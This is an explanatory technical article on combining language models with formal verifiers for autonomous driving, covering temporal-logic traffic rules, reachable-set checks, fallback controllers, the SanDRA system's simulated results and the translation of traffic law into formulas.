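# Language models with formal verifiers in autonomous driving and robot control

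## Why a language model is paired with a verifier, and what a verifier proves

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and many current ones take images as well as words. Several research groups working on self-driving cars and robots now combine the two. The language model suggests, for example, a manoeuvre, a multi-step plan or a safety rule. A separate program, the verifier, then checks whether the suggestion satisfies a specification, which is a requirement written in a formal language. The system accepts the suggestion only after the verifier approves it.

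Pairing a language model with a verifier is worthwhile only if the model contributes something that conventional planning software lacks and its output is too unreliable to use unchecked. Decent evidence supports both conditions, though much of it comes from small or experimental models.

### What the language model is for

Straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*). The difficulty lies in the rest. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A human driver guesses that a child may follow and slows down before any child is visible. A rule-based planner slows down only if an engineer anticipated this case, and hand-written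 rules become harder to manage as the exceptions multiply. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on plenty of text about children and balls.

Wagner and colleagues tested whether this kind of background knowledge helps. They recorded a thousand rare scenarios over two years, among them roadworks, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They scored planned paths from 0 (a crash) to 10 (what an expert would drive), where 4 means a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction. Two conventional neural planners, UniAD and DMAD, averaged 3.3 and 3.5. Alpamayo 2, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it outputs a path, averaged 5.1, but AutoVLA, which also writes out its reasoning, averaged 3.1. So there is a gain over the conventional planners' low scores, but not for every model.

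Passengers' spoken requests are another reason. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an open-ended request into a short program. The program schedules conventional motion planners, which compute the path from equations of the vehicle's motion. The system completed more requests than earlier methods and tolerated slow answers from the language model fairly well. It is hard to tell whether a car is following an instruction, because a car that turns left on request may have been about to turn left anyway. *Language2Drive* (2026) therefore runs each simulated scene twice from identical starting conditions, for example once with the instruction to turn left and once with the instruction to go straight.

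Some rules exist only as prose. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that looks up the traffic law for the current situation and has a language model interpret it. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant provision and the model concludes that the car should stop. Finding the right provision is a separate task. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests language models on matching Chinese traffic laws to the driving situations they govern. One provision may apply to several situations, and if the model leaves one out, the car will not retrieve the provision in that situation.

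### Why the output needs a check

Language models routinely produce false statements. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, trace this to training, which optimises for likely text and not for true text. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) give examples from driving in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*. They asked six open models yes-or-no driving questions about road photographs. The best model reached about 78% accuracy on questions about bad weather, but when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image, models often still gave confident driving advice. In explaining wrong answers, they cited wet roads and blocked views that were not in the picture. Five of the six scored close to chance or below it on negated weather questions, which ask whether the driver should *not* do something. Changing a clear scene to fog,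 rain or snow altered between 13 and 39% of the answers, depending on the model, though this figure is harder to interpret because not every answer should change.

These models are small, with two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. But models built for driving make similar errors. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), when a pedestrian was in the car's lane, a model called ORION had a hallucination rate of 50 to 72%, depending on the distance, and two versions of Alpamayo had rates of 17 to 21%. The Alpamayo models also attributed actions to stopped cars that were not in the way, such as a white sedan "overtaking in the left lane". When a stopped car blocked the road, their recorded hallucination rate was zero.

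A second weakness is that a language model predicts likely next words without having to account for the car's mass, its tyres' grip or its shortest stopping distance. It can output "brake gently and move left" without calculating whether there is room. Wagner and colleagues compared the actions that ten models stated in their reasoning with the paths the same models then output. In 50 to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one stated action disagreed with the path. The researchers then ran the stated actions through a kinematic model, a small set of equations that turns acceleration and steering into positions. For eight of the ten models, the resulting paths scored better than the model's own, so the equations were often better at turning stated actions into motion. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo versions, which were also the best planners of the ten. Newer training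 methods may close the gap between stated and planned actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports a mismatch 78 points smaller than that of MindDrive, another driving model, on the same routes. Closing this gap would not ensure that the stated actions are safe.

Finally, commercial language-model services do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes this to providers processing requests in batches, updating models silently and replacing low-level code. Rewording a question can also change the answer. Gangisetty and colleagues found that models were 79 to 87% consistent when a weather question was rephrased, and only 55 to 61% consistent on a set of questions about junctions. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous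 Driving* (2026) reports that planned paths also changed with the phrasing and clarity of the passenger's instruction. This variation makes ordinary testing less informative, because passing a test once is only weak evidence that a model will pass it again.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove properties of a large neural network itself, because of its size and because nobody can write down what correct behaviour would be for such an open-ended component. They recommend using the models as "constrained assistants" and checking their outputs independently wherever correctness has a formal definition.

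That idea is older than language models, and it works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the list but is prevented from adding, deleting or altering items, and a single pass then checks that the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whoever or whatever does the fast sorting. Sha points out that a human being could do it; a language model could too. Driving is harder to check this way because somebody must first write an exact definition of "safe driving", whereas "sorted" already has one.

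### The three parts of a guarantee

Every formal guarantee consists of a model of the system, a specification, and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. For example, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked the software that selects highway manoeuvres in a driving system by Bosch and Cariad. The three parts are easy to see in this example because it doesn't involve a language model.

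The model is a transition system, written S = ⟨X, I, T⟩. X is a list of variables, such as the positions, speeds and lanes of all the cars. The formula I describes the permitted starting states, and the formula T describes which states may follow a given state. König and colleagues' version has three straight lanes and advances in one-second steps. At every step, each of the other cars may pick a new whole-number acceleration from −8 to +6 m/s² and may start or abandon a lane change. A state is reachable if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it from a permitted starting state.

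The specification is a formula P about the variables, for instance that no two cars collide. The proof establishes S ⊨ P, which means that P is true in every reachable state. A program called a model checker attempts the proof. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, a step-by-step trace leading to the violation, which engineers can replay in a simulator. König and colleagues found two safety-relevant faults this way in intermediate versions of the real planner. They could not publish the real code, so they reproduced the faults in a simplified planner, repaired them there, and obtained a proof for the repaired version.

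The proof covers everything that can happen in the verifier's model, while a test drive samples only a few possibilities. König and colleagues assume perfect sensors and perfect execution of commands. They also exclude extreme malice by other drivers. They assume the car can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 m/s². Some such limit is unavoidable, because no planner can prevent a determined driver from ramming the car. The guarantee is therefore model-relative, meaning that it holds in the verifier's model and applies to the road only as far as the model is accurate.

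### A rule about order, checked against a plan

"No collision" can be checked at each moment separately, but many traffic rules concern the order of events. For example, a driver has to stop at a stop sign before entering the junction, which can't be checked by looking at a single moment.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements of this kind. Its building blocks are predicates, true-or-false statements about the current state such as "the car is in lane 2". Ordinary connectives join them, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", and so do operators about time: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The stop-sign rule can be written as

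G ( sign → ( ¬junction U stopped ) )

The formula means that whenever the car faces a stop sign, it is not in the junction until it has stopped. More exactly, "p U q" is true at a given step if q is true at that step or a later one, and p is true at every step from the given step until then.

| Step | Action | sign | stopped | junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive along the side street | no | no | no |
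| 2 | Approach the line | yes | no | no |
| 3 | Halt at the line | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | Cross | no | no | yes |

At steps 1 and 4 the car faces no sign, so the "if" part is false and there is nothing more to check. At step 2 it does face one, so the checker searches the later steps, finds the halt at step 3, and confirms that the car is still outside the junction at step 2. At step 3 the car has already stopped. The formula inside G is true at all four steps, so the plan passes.

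Suppose the car only slows to walking pace at step 3, so that "stopped" becomes "no". Looking ahead from step 2, the checker finds no halt at step 3 and then finds the car in the junction at step 4, so the plan fails. The checker can also report that the duty to stop arose at step 2 and that the car broke it at step 4. This feedback is far more useful to a language model than a bare rejection.

The logic here is sound, but other parts of the process can still go wrong, including the formula. "Until" requires the stop to come eventually, so a car that sees the sign and then turns into a driveway before the line violates the rule, even though it never went near the junction. Whoever wrote the formula presumably did not intend to forbid this, but the verifier checks only the formula. A similar question arises when a plan ends at step 2. Standard LTL describes sequences that never end, so a tool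 that checks finite plans needs a convention for the last step.

The other problem is that the table can be wrong, because in practice a perception system or a vision-language model fills in the columns. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) distinguishes objects that a model reports although they are absent, objects it misses, and objects it miscounts. If the model reports a stop sign that isn't there, the car stops needlessly. If it misses a real one, the "sign" column reads "no" in every row, so the rule never requires the car to stop, and a car that rolls through the junction passes the check with a valid proof.

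### Where a car can be one second from now

The table also assumes that the car can stop by step 3. Whether it can depends on speed, distance and brakes, and verifiers use reachable sets to check this. A vehicle's reachable set contains all the states it could be in after a given time, given its dynamics and the allowed inputs.

Take a car that travels at 10 m/s and may accelerate anywhere between −6 and +2 m/s². With a constant acceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* covers the distance

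d = vt + ½at²

in time *t*. After one second of full braking, the car is 10 − 3 = 7 m further on. After one second of full acceleration it is 10 + 1 = 11 m further on. Any other use of the pedals during that second leaves it somewhere in between, so the reachable positions form the interval from 7 to 11 m.

Suppose an obstacle begins at 10 m. The car can stay clear of it, because full braking leaves the car at 7 m. But it isn't certain to stay clear, because full acceleration would take it to 11 m. Both answers come from the same interval, 7 m to 11 m. One safe way of driving is enough to show that the car can stay clear, but it is certain to do so only if every possible way of driving is safe.

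For a driving system's own car, it is enough to show that a safe acceleration exists, because the system can choose it. The system doesn't control the car in the next lane, so it needs a guarantee that holds whatever that car does. Predicting every movement another road user could make under stated assumptions, rather than only the most likely one, is called set-based prediction. Verifiers for real traffic have to do this for several vehicles at once and account for steering.

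The answer to the "can" question may change from "yes" to "no" as the car moves. If the car brakes at only 1 m/s², after one second it has travelled 9.5 m and is still half a metre clear. But it is moving at 9 m/s and needs another 6.75 m to stop even with full braking, so it will crash. Had it braked fully from the start, it would have stopped after 8.3 m. As well as checking that the car is clear at the end of the second, the verifier must therefore look further ahead or establish that the car can still stop safely from there.

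Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation once the model includes steering and tyres, so verifiers usually compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the true one and may be larger. Suppose a tool returns 6.5 to 11.5 m for the car above. If the obstacle begins at 12 m, the car is sure to stay clear, because the true interval lies inside the computed one. If the obstacle begins at 11.2 m, the tool returns "no" when the correct result is "yes". This false alarm slows the car somewhat but does not make it less safe. When the question is whether the car can stay clear, the extra margin can instead produce a false "yes". If the obstacle begins at 6.8 m, the computed set includes free road at 6.5 m, where the real car cannot be. Showing that the car can stay clear therefore requires a sequence of braking and steering that the vehicle is able to carry out, not just an overlap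 between the computed set and some free road.

### When the answer is no

When a verifier rejects a plan, the car is still moving, so something else has to control it. The classic solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in an article in 2001. A complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time, while a simple, verified controller stands by. Decision logic monitors the state of the machine and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of Sha's article, compares the timing of this switch to stopping a car that is heading for a wall, where waiting until just before the impact is too late. The switch must come while the machine is still in its recovery region, the set of states from which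 the simple controller can bring it back without breaking any limit on the way. Sha computes this region as an ellipsoid that fits inside the limits and that the machine never leaves once the simple controller is in charge. As he explained in 2008, the decision logic rejects a command that might lead out of the region and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt", so it does not have to judge whether the command is good, which is often impossible. He gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is supposed to stay within the range that an older, simpler one, based on the control laws of the 747, can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a version for mobile robots in which the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. If engineers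 draw the recovery region too small, the decision logic takes control away from the better controller when there is no need.

Four questions are enough to distinguish systems that pair a language model with a verifier. The first is what the language model proposes, which might be one manoeuvre from a short list, a whole plan, or a rule that will govern thousands of later decisions. The second is what the verifier checks, including which model and specification it uses and whether it tests for "can" or "sure". The third is what happens after a rejection. The system might try the next proposal, send the plan back for repair, or switch to a fallback, meaning a simpler controller or stored manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance. The fourth is which parts remain unchecked. In the stop sign example, these are the "sign" column and the formula with its driveway problem.

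## Ranking driving manoeuvres and checking them with reachable sets

In its most limited role in driving, a language model proposes one manoeuvre from a short list. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, built an early system of this type for a simulated three-lane motorway. A template describes the surrounding traffic in sentences, for example that a certain car is ahead in the right lane and moving more slowly. GPT-4 reads these sentences and names a target lane. A conventional controller then tries to compute a path in that lane, and the proposal passes the safety check if the controller finds one.

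The controller uses model-predictive control, which means that at every time step it computes the best sequence of accelerations and steering movements for the next few steps but carries out only the first. The best sequence moves the car as far forward as possible with few abrupt changes. It must also obey the equations of the car's motion, stay on the road and in the chosen lane, and keep a minimum distance L from the other cars in that lane. If some sequence meets all these conditions, the problem is feasible and the car drives on. If none does, GPT-4 is told that its choice failed and picks again. If no lane is feasible, the car stays in its current lane and brakes.

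The language model also makes the controller's task easier by choosing the lane. Otherwise the controller must solve a much harder optimisation problem, which Wang and colleagues found often had no solution. When GPT-4 chose the lane, the car had no collisions in five runs of 300 steps. DriveLikeAHuman, an earlier language-model driver, crashed in four of its five runs, and a failed call to the language model spoiled the fifth. A more elaborate version completed 17 lane changes without a collision. When the researchers removed the fallback braking, the collision rate rose to 23%.

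A strength of this check is that a feasible problem comes with an actual sequence of commands, but the check does not fully prove safety. Wang and colleagues predict an interval for the position of each surrounding car and assume that the true position lies inside it. The distance condition, as printed, keeps the car at least L away from both ends of the interval. Suppose L is 5 m and another car will be somewhere between 100 and 120 m. A planned position of 110 m satisfies the condition because it is 10 m from either end, but the other car may be exactly there. The plan also stops after a fixed number of steps, and no condition ensures that the car can still brake safely from its last position. The fallback ignores the car behind, and the method does not establish that the brakes can deliver the calculated deceleration.

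*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) closes most of these gaps. The system, developed at the Technical University of Munich, keeps the short list of manoeuvres but replaces the feasibility check with reachable sets, temporal logic and a fallback that has its own proof.

### From a scene to a formula

At the start of each cycle, a program describes the scene in words by filling a template with the type of road, the weather, the neighbouring lanes and the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. For each relevant nearby vehicle, it adds the lane, distance, speed and time to collision, which is the time left until impact if nothing changes. The text can also include traffic rules and a passenger's wish, such as "drive faster". The program offers only actions that the road permits, so it offers no lane changes on a single-lane road.

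The language model reasons in writing and then returns three pairs of actions, best first. Each pair combines one of four actions along the road with one of three across it, which makes twelve possible pairs. A fixed dictionary translates the actions into formulas, where *a* is the car's acceleration in m/s²:

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | G (−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) |
| Accelerate | G (a > 0.2) |
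| Decelerate | G (a < −0.2) |
| Stop | F G (standstill) |
| Follow lane | G (in current lane) |
| Left lane | F G (in left lane) |
| Right lane | F G (in right lane) |

Lin and colleagues use a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. "Always" means at every step up to the horizon, the last step the verifier considers. "F G" means that a statement becomes true at some step and stays true until the horizon, which only requires it to be true at the last step. "Right lane" therefore requires the car to end up in the right lane but doesn't specify when it crosses over.

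The lane predicate is also permissive, because a car counts as being in a lane if any part of it overlaps that lane. A car with one wheel over the line at the end of the planning horizon has completed "right lane" but also still counts as following its old lane. This doesn't affect safety, since collisions are checked separately, but an approved lane change may move the car less far into the new lane than the passenger expects.

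The twelve pairs don't cover every way of driving. For example, a car that brakes for a second and then continues at constant speed neither decelerates throughout nor keeps its speed throughout. So even if the verifier rejected all twelve pairs, a safe manoeuvre might still exist.

The verifier joins the two formulas of a pair with "and", so "accelerate, follow lane" becomes G (a > 0.2) ∧ G (in current lane). It then adds three German traffic rules in the same way: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without a reason, and obey the speed limit. Putting these rules in the language model's prompt is no substitute for verification, because when Lin and colleagues did so, the model's first choices were safe only slightly more often.

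### The safe distance

German law requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. As a formula, the rule is that whenever a vehicle precedes the car, the gap between them exceeds

d = v² / 2b − w² / 2c + vt

where *v* is the car's own speed and *b* its strongest braking, *w* and *c* are the same quantities for the vehicle ahead, and *t* is the reaction time. The first term is the car's own braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle ahead, and the third is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

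Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead both drive at 20 m/s. The car can brake at 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s², and the car's reaction time is 0.4 s. Once braking, the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop and the vehicle ahead needs 400/20 = 20 m. The car also travels 8 m before it starts braking, so the required gap is 33.3 − 20 + 8 = 21.3 m.

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead can brake at 12 m/s², which raises the required gap to 24.7 m. Few road cars can brake that hard, so this assumption is cautious. The figure of 6 m/s² for the car itself, however, is too high for a slippery road. If the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the car needs a gap of 41.3 m, but the verifier would still accept 24.7 m. The language model's prompt includes the weather, but the verifier uses the same braking limit in all the experiments.

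### Two ways of predicting the other cars

For each time step *k*, the verifier computes the set R(k) of states that the car can reach without colliding or violating the formula. It approves a pair if R(k) is non-empty at every step up to the horizon. Otherwise it checks the next pair on the list.

The result depends on how the verifier predicts the other vehicles' positions. It can use each vehicle's most likely trajectory, which in the highway simulations is constant speed, or set-based prediction, which here covers accelerations of up to 12 m/s². For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the most likely position after 1.6 seconds is 32 m further on, while set-based prediction gives a range of 16.6 to 47.4 m if only the acceleration limit constrains the vehicle. After three seconds, the most likely position is 60 m further on and the range is 16.7 to 114 m. This growth is presumably why the simulations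 use a three-second horizon with most likely trajectories but only 1.6 seconds with sets.

Magdici and Althoff point out in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that relying on the most likely trajectory is risky, because an unexpected manoeuvre by another driver may leave the car with no way to avoid a collision. SanDRA's full design uses set-based prediction to determine which states would be collisions, and the most likely trajectories to determine which states would break a traffic rule. The collision check therefore covers every movement within the limits, while the traffic-rule check covers only the expected one. If the vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly, the car may end up closer than the safe distance even though the verifier worked correctly.

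### Three proposals at a junction in Göppingen

Lin and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a scene from Göppingen, a town in southern Germany. The car is approaching a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s and is already braking at 2.1 m/s². There is a vehicle ahead and another lane to the right. The passenger's command is "drive faster", and the verifier looks 25 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. GPT-4o returns this ranking:

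1. Accelerate, right lane
2. Keep speed, right lane
3. Decelerate, follow lane

The verifier first uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles and leaves out traffic rules. For the first proposal, the reachable set shrinks until little is left at step 23. At step 24, the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covers the rest, so the set is empty and the verifier rejects the proposal. The proposal would have passed with a horizon of 2.3 seconds instead of 2.5. The second proposal also leads to empty sets because of collisions. The third keeps a non-empty set at every step, even when the verifier switches to set-based prediction.

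Once the verifier adds the traffic rules, however, the third proposal fails too. The car is going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it has to break one rule or the other. No approved pair remains, so the fallback brakes the car to a stop. The rule against abrupt braking allows this because Lin and colleagues define the fallback as a valid reason to brake.

The car therefore comes to a full stop, even though the passenger asked to go faster. This may not be the best outcome, since "Decelerate, follow lane" had passed the collision check for the next 2.5 seconds and might have disrupted the traffic behind less.

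### What an empty set proves

SanDRA's reachable sets are over-approximations, so if the computed set is empty, the true set is also empty and no manoeuvre of the proposed type exists. The rejection of "accelerate, right lane" therefore proves that, within the verifier's model, no way of accelerating into the right lane avoids the predicted path of the vehicle ahead.

A non-empty set proves much less, because the over-approximation may have added every state in it. The small set remaining at step 23 could have been a real gap in the traffic or only states added by the over-approximation. Lin and colleagues call an approved action "provably safe", but the set computation has only failed to prove it unsafe.

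The trajectory planner, a conventional program that receives the sets as constraints, can supply the missing half of the proof. It samples many trajectories inside the sets and selects the best, which is faster than searching the whole road. The selected trajectory is the concrete manoeuvre needed for the proof, provided that it obeys the car's equations of motion, satisfies the formula and stays clear of every position the other vehicles could occupy. The planner has to check these conditions on the trajectory itself, because a trajectory inside the computed sets can still violate them. If the planner finds no trajectory that meets them, the system has to treat the pair as rejected.

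SanDRA also allows a controller to carry out an approved pair directly, without a planner. This leaves a larger gap between what was checked and what the car does. A non-empty set is evidence that the car can avoid a collision by decelerating, but "decelerate" covers rates from just over 0.2 to 6 m/s². If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, braking too gently will cause a crash even though the pair was approved correctly.

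### Staying safe after the horizon

The collision check covers a trajectory only up to the horizon. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, 10 m apart, with traffic in the neighbouring lanes. The front car brakes at 12 m/s², and the rear car immediately brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s². After 1.6 seconds, the horizon in the set-based simulations, the front car has moved 16.6 m and the rear car 24.3 m, so 2.3 m remain between them. The check finds a non-empty set at every step and approves "decelerate, follow lane". But the rear car is still moving at 10.4 m/s and needs another 9 m to stop, while the front car has almost stopped. The cars needed to start at least 16.7 m apart to avoid a crash.

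The remedy is a fallback trajectory that the system computes alongside the proposals. It ends in an invariably safe state, meaning one in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing on the hard shoulder. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out the principle that a car carries out an intended trajectory only after verification and otherwise follows its fail-safe one. The guarantee rests on an induction:

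- At the start, the car has a verified fallback.
- Before it drives the next stretch, the system verifies that stretch together with a new fallback that begins where the stretch ends.
- If both pass, the car drives the stretch and has a new fallback at the end of it.
- If either fails, the car follows the old fallback, which is still valid because its verification already covered every permitted movement of the other vehicles.

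By this argument, the car always has a safe fallback, regardless of how long it drives or how good the language model's proposals are. If the model loses its connection, answers too late or invents an action, the car keeps the fallback it already had.

To use this argument, the system must recognise invariably safe states quickly. An earlier paper by Pek and Althoff provides an under-approximation of the set of these states, which contains only invariably safe states but misses some of them. This is the right direction of error for approving a plan, and SanDRA's reachable sets err in the opposite direction.

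The induction assumes a safe starting state, so it gives no guarantee to a car that starts out too close to the one in front. It also assumes that other road users behave legally. Hard braking, for example, is safe only if the driver behind has kept the required distance. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues make the same exception for traffic rules in *No More Traffic Tickets*, arguing that an automated vehicle can fully control its own compliance unless others breach the rules. The guarantee also requires the sensors to have detected every other road user.

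### Results on a simulated motorway

Lin and colleagues tested SanDRA in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, with GPT-4o as the language model. They used three settings: four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic, and five lanes with dense traffic. In each setting, they ran ten starting situations three times each, for a total of 30 runs. Each run lasted 30 decision steps of 0.2 seconds, or six seconds.

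They compared four versions of SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver that uses a memory of earlier drives and reflects on its own decisions but has no formal verifier. Each cell of the table gives one figure for each of the three settings, in the order above.

| System | Runs without a collision (%) | Steps in fallback (%) | Distance in completed runs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7 | none | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 |
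| SanDRA, likeliest trajectories, no rules | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3 | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3 | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 |
| SanDRA, likeliest trajectories, with rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100 | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1 | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, no rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9 | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, with rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8 | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 |

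When the verifier predicted only the most likely trajectories and applied no traffic rules, it helped in dense traffic but not in moderate traffic, where SanDRA completed 25 of 30 runs and DiLu completed 28. The reliability of a formal check depends on the predictions it uses. Both versions that used set-based prediction completed all 90 of their runs.

Adding the traffic rules to the most likely trajectories worked nearly as well, with one collision in 90 runs. The safe-distance formula probably explains this, because it compares braking distances to a standstill and assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake at 12 m/s². The rule therefore compensates for a prediction based on constant speed. In the example with two cars 10 m apart, the collision check approved the manoeuvre, but the rule requires 24.7 m and would have rejected it.

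With set-based prediction, however, the rules raised the share of steps in fallback from between 4 and 8% to about 26%, and cut the distance travelled from 86–114 m to 70–86 m. Part of this effect comes from the test itself, because most runs began with the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the rule allows, so it spent the first steps braking and then had to catch up. A longer test would show how much of the effect remains once the car has established its distance.

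Without the rules, set-based prediction reduced the distance travelled only slightly in moderate traffic, but the ride was probably unpleasant. The car complied with the rule against abrupt braking in only 14 to 16 of 30 steps, compared with 15 to 24 for DiLu. Even with both set-based prediction and the rules, the car managed only about 20 or 21 steps per run without a collision or any rule violation, compared with 8 to 12 for DiLu.

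The 90 runs had no collisions, which is encouraging, but they total only nine minutes of driving. This result is statistically compatible with a collision in about one run in 30, and perhaps more, because the repeated runs share starting situations. The traffic was also fairly predictable, since the other cars followed a standard car-following formula.

The simulated system also differed from the one in the induction proof. The simulator has only five built-in actions, so "left lane" became the same command whether the language model had paired it with accelerating, braking or keeping speed. The fallback was the simulator's "slower" action with stronger braking, instead of a verified trajectory to a safe state. The results therefore support the filter's practical use, but the guarantee for unlimited time rests only on the proof.

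### What the language model adds

Verification took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, and a small version of Qwen3 with fewer than a billion parameters, running on a desktop computer, took 0.67 seconds. A simulator can pause until the answer arrives. On a road, a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 111 m while waiting for GPT-4o and 13 m while waiting for the small model. If the car switched to its fallback immediately and braked at 6 m/s², it would stop after 3.3 seconds, before GPT-4o had answered.

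In a revised version of the paper, Lin and colleagues also timed the verifier on all twelve pairs in random order. Checking all twelve took longer than checking the language model's top three, but less time than querying the model. The system could therefore skip the model, check every pair, and choose among the approved ones by a simple criterion such as speed.

Decisions would be just as safe without the language model, because the safety guarantee does not depend on it. Wang and Althoff also obtain provably safe decisions by combining online reachability analysis with a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The language model is therefore worth its delay only if it makes better choices.

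The evidence that the language model's ranking helps is modest. Lin and colleagues tested the ranking on 800 recorded traffic scenes from Munich. In 99.8% of cases, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals passed the check. But the check covered only one second, used the recorded movements of the other vehicles and left out the traffic rules. At least one of three random proposals might have passed nearly as often. The closed-loop comparison doesn't show whether the ranking helps either, because none of the four versions of SanDRA replaced the language model with a fixed or random order.

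The researchers also compared the model's proposals with what the recorded drivers did. Its first choice matched the driver in 52% of cases for keeping speed and in less than 2% for lane changes. A mismatch may not be a mistake, because more than one manoeuvre is often sensible. Training on 2,000 scenes from German motorways raised the agreement considerably, and the small Qwen3 model then did about as well as GPT-4o. This suggests that the task depends more on imitating ordinary driving than on broad knowledge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may rank manoeuvres better, but a better ranking is of little use if it arrives after the car has to decide.

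Language gives passengers a convenient way to state preferences. Lin and colleagues tried "drive aggressively", "drive cautiously" and no command, and the cautious command produced the most safe proposals. A three-position switch could convey the same choices, so more open-ended requests would better test what language adds.

SanDRA makes little use of a language model's knowledge of rare situations, such as a ball rolling into the street, because the model receives only what the template describes. The program that fills in the template can include the ball only if it can recognise one and the template has a place for it. Lin and colleagues plan to add camera images, which would give the model information the verifier doesn't already have.

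With only twelve options, the verifier could instead check all twelve pairs first. A simple rule would then choose a default, and the language model would override that default whenever its answer came in time. The system would have to verify the model's choice again, because the traffic would have changed in the meantime.

Checking every possible sequence of manoeuvres becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. With twelve options at each step, there are 248,832 possible sequences of five manoeuvres, so a language model that suggests three good ones greatly reduces the verifier's work.

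## Translating traffic law into logic

SanDRA gave its verifier the three German traffic rules already written as formulas. A full traffic code contains far more rules, and writing each one as a formula takes someone who knows both the law and temporal logic. Several research groups therefore let a language model do the translation. The verifier rejects a bad manoeuvre proposed by a language model, but it has nothing to check a bad formula against, so it enforces the mistake on every manoeuvre that follows.

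### From a sentence to a formula

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers translated German motorway rules by hand. These researchers extracted the rule from the legal text, made it concrete, defined predicates, and composed the formula. The same steps can translate the duty to stop at the line before entering a junction.

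Extraction yields a duty (stop), a place (the line) and an order (before entering). To make the rule concrete, somebody has to choose numbers that the law doesn't give. For instance, a car might count as standing still below 0.1 m/s and as being at the line when its front bumper is within a metre of it. The predicates are then "at_line", "standstill" and "junction", and a translator might join them like this:

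G ( at_line → F standstill )

In words, whenever the car is at the line, it eventually stands still. That sounds like the rule, but consider the following drive:

| Step | Action | at_line | standstill | junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approach | no | no | no |
| 2 | Roll up to the line | yes | no | no |
| 3 | Roll into the junction | no | no | yes |
| 4 | Stop behind a queue in the junction | no | yes | yes |

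The car is at the line only at step 2. Looking ahead from there, the checker finds a standstill at step 4, so the drive passes. The formula requires a stop but doesn't require it to come before the junction. This one does:

G ( at_line → ( ¬junction U ( at_line ∧ standstill ) ) )

The checker now searches from step 2 for a step at which the car is both at the line and standing still. There is none, and the car is in the junction at step 3, so the drive fails. Both formulas are grammatical, use sensible predicates and accept a driver who stops properly, but only the second expresses the rule. The second formula is also stricter than the stop-sign formula in the introduction, which would accept a stop in a queue 40 m before the line.

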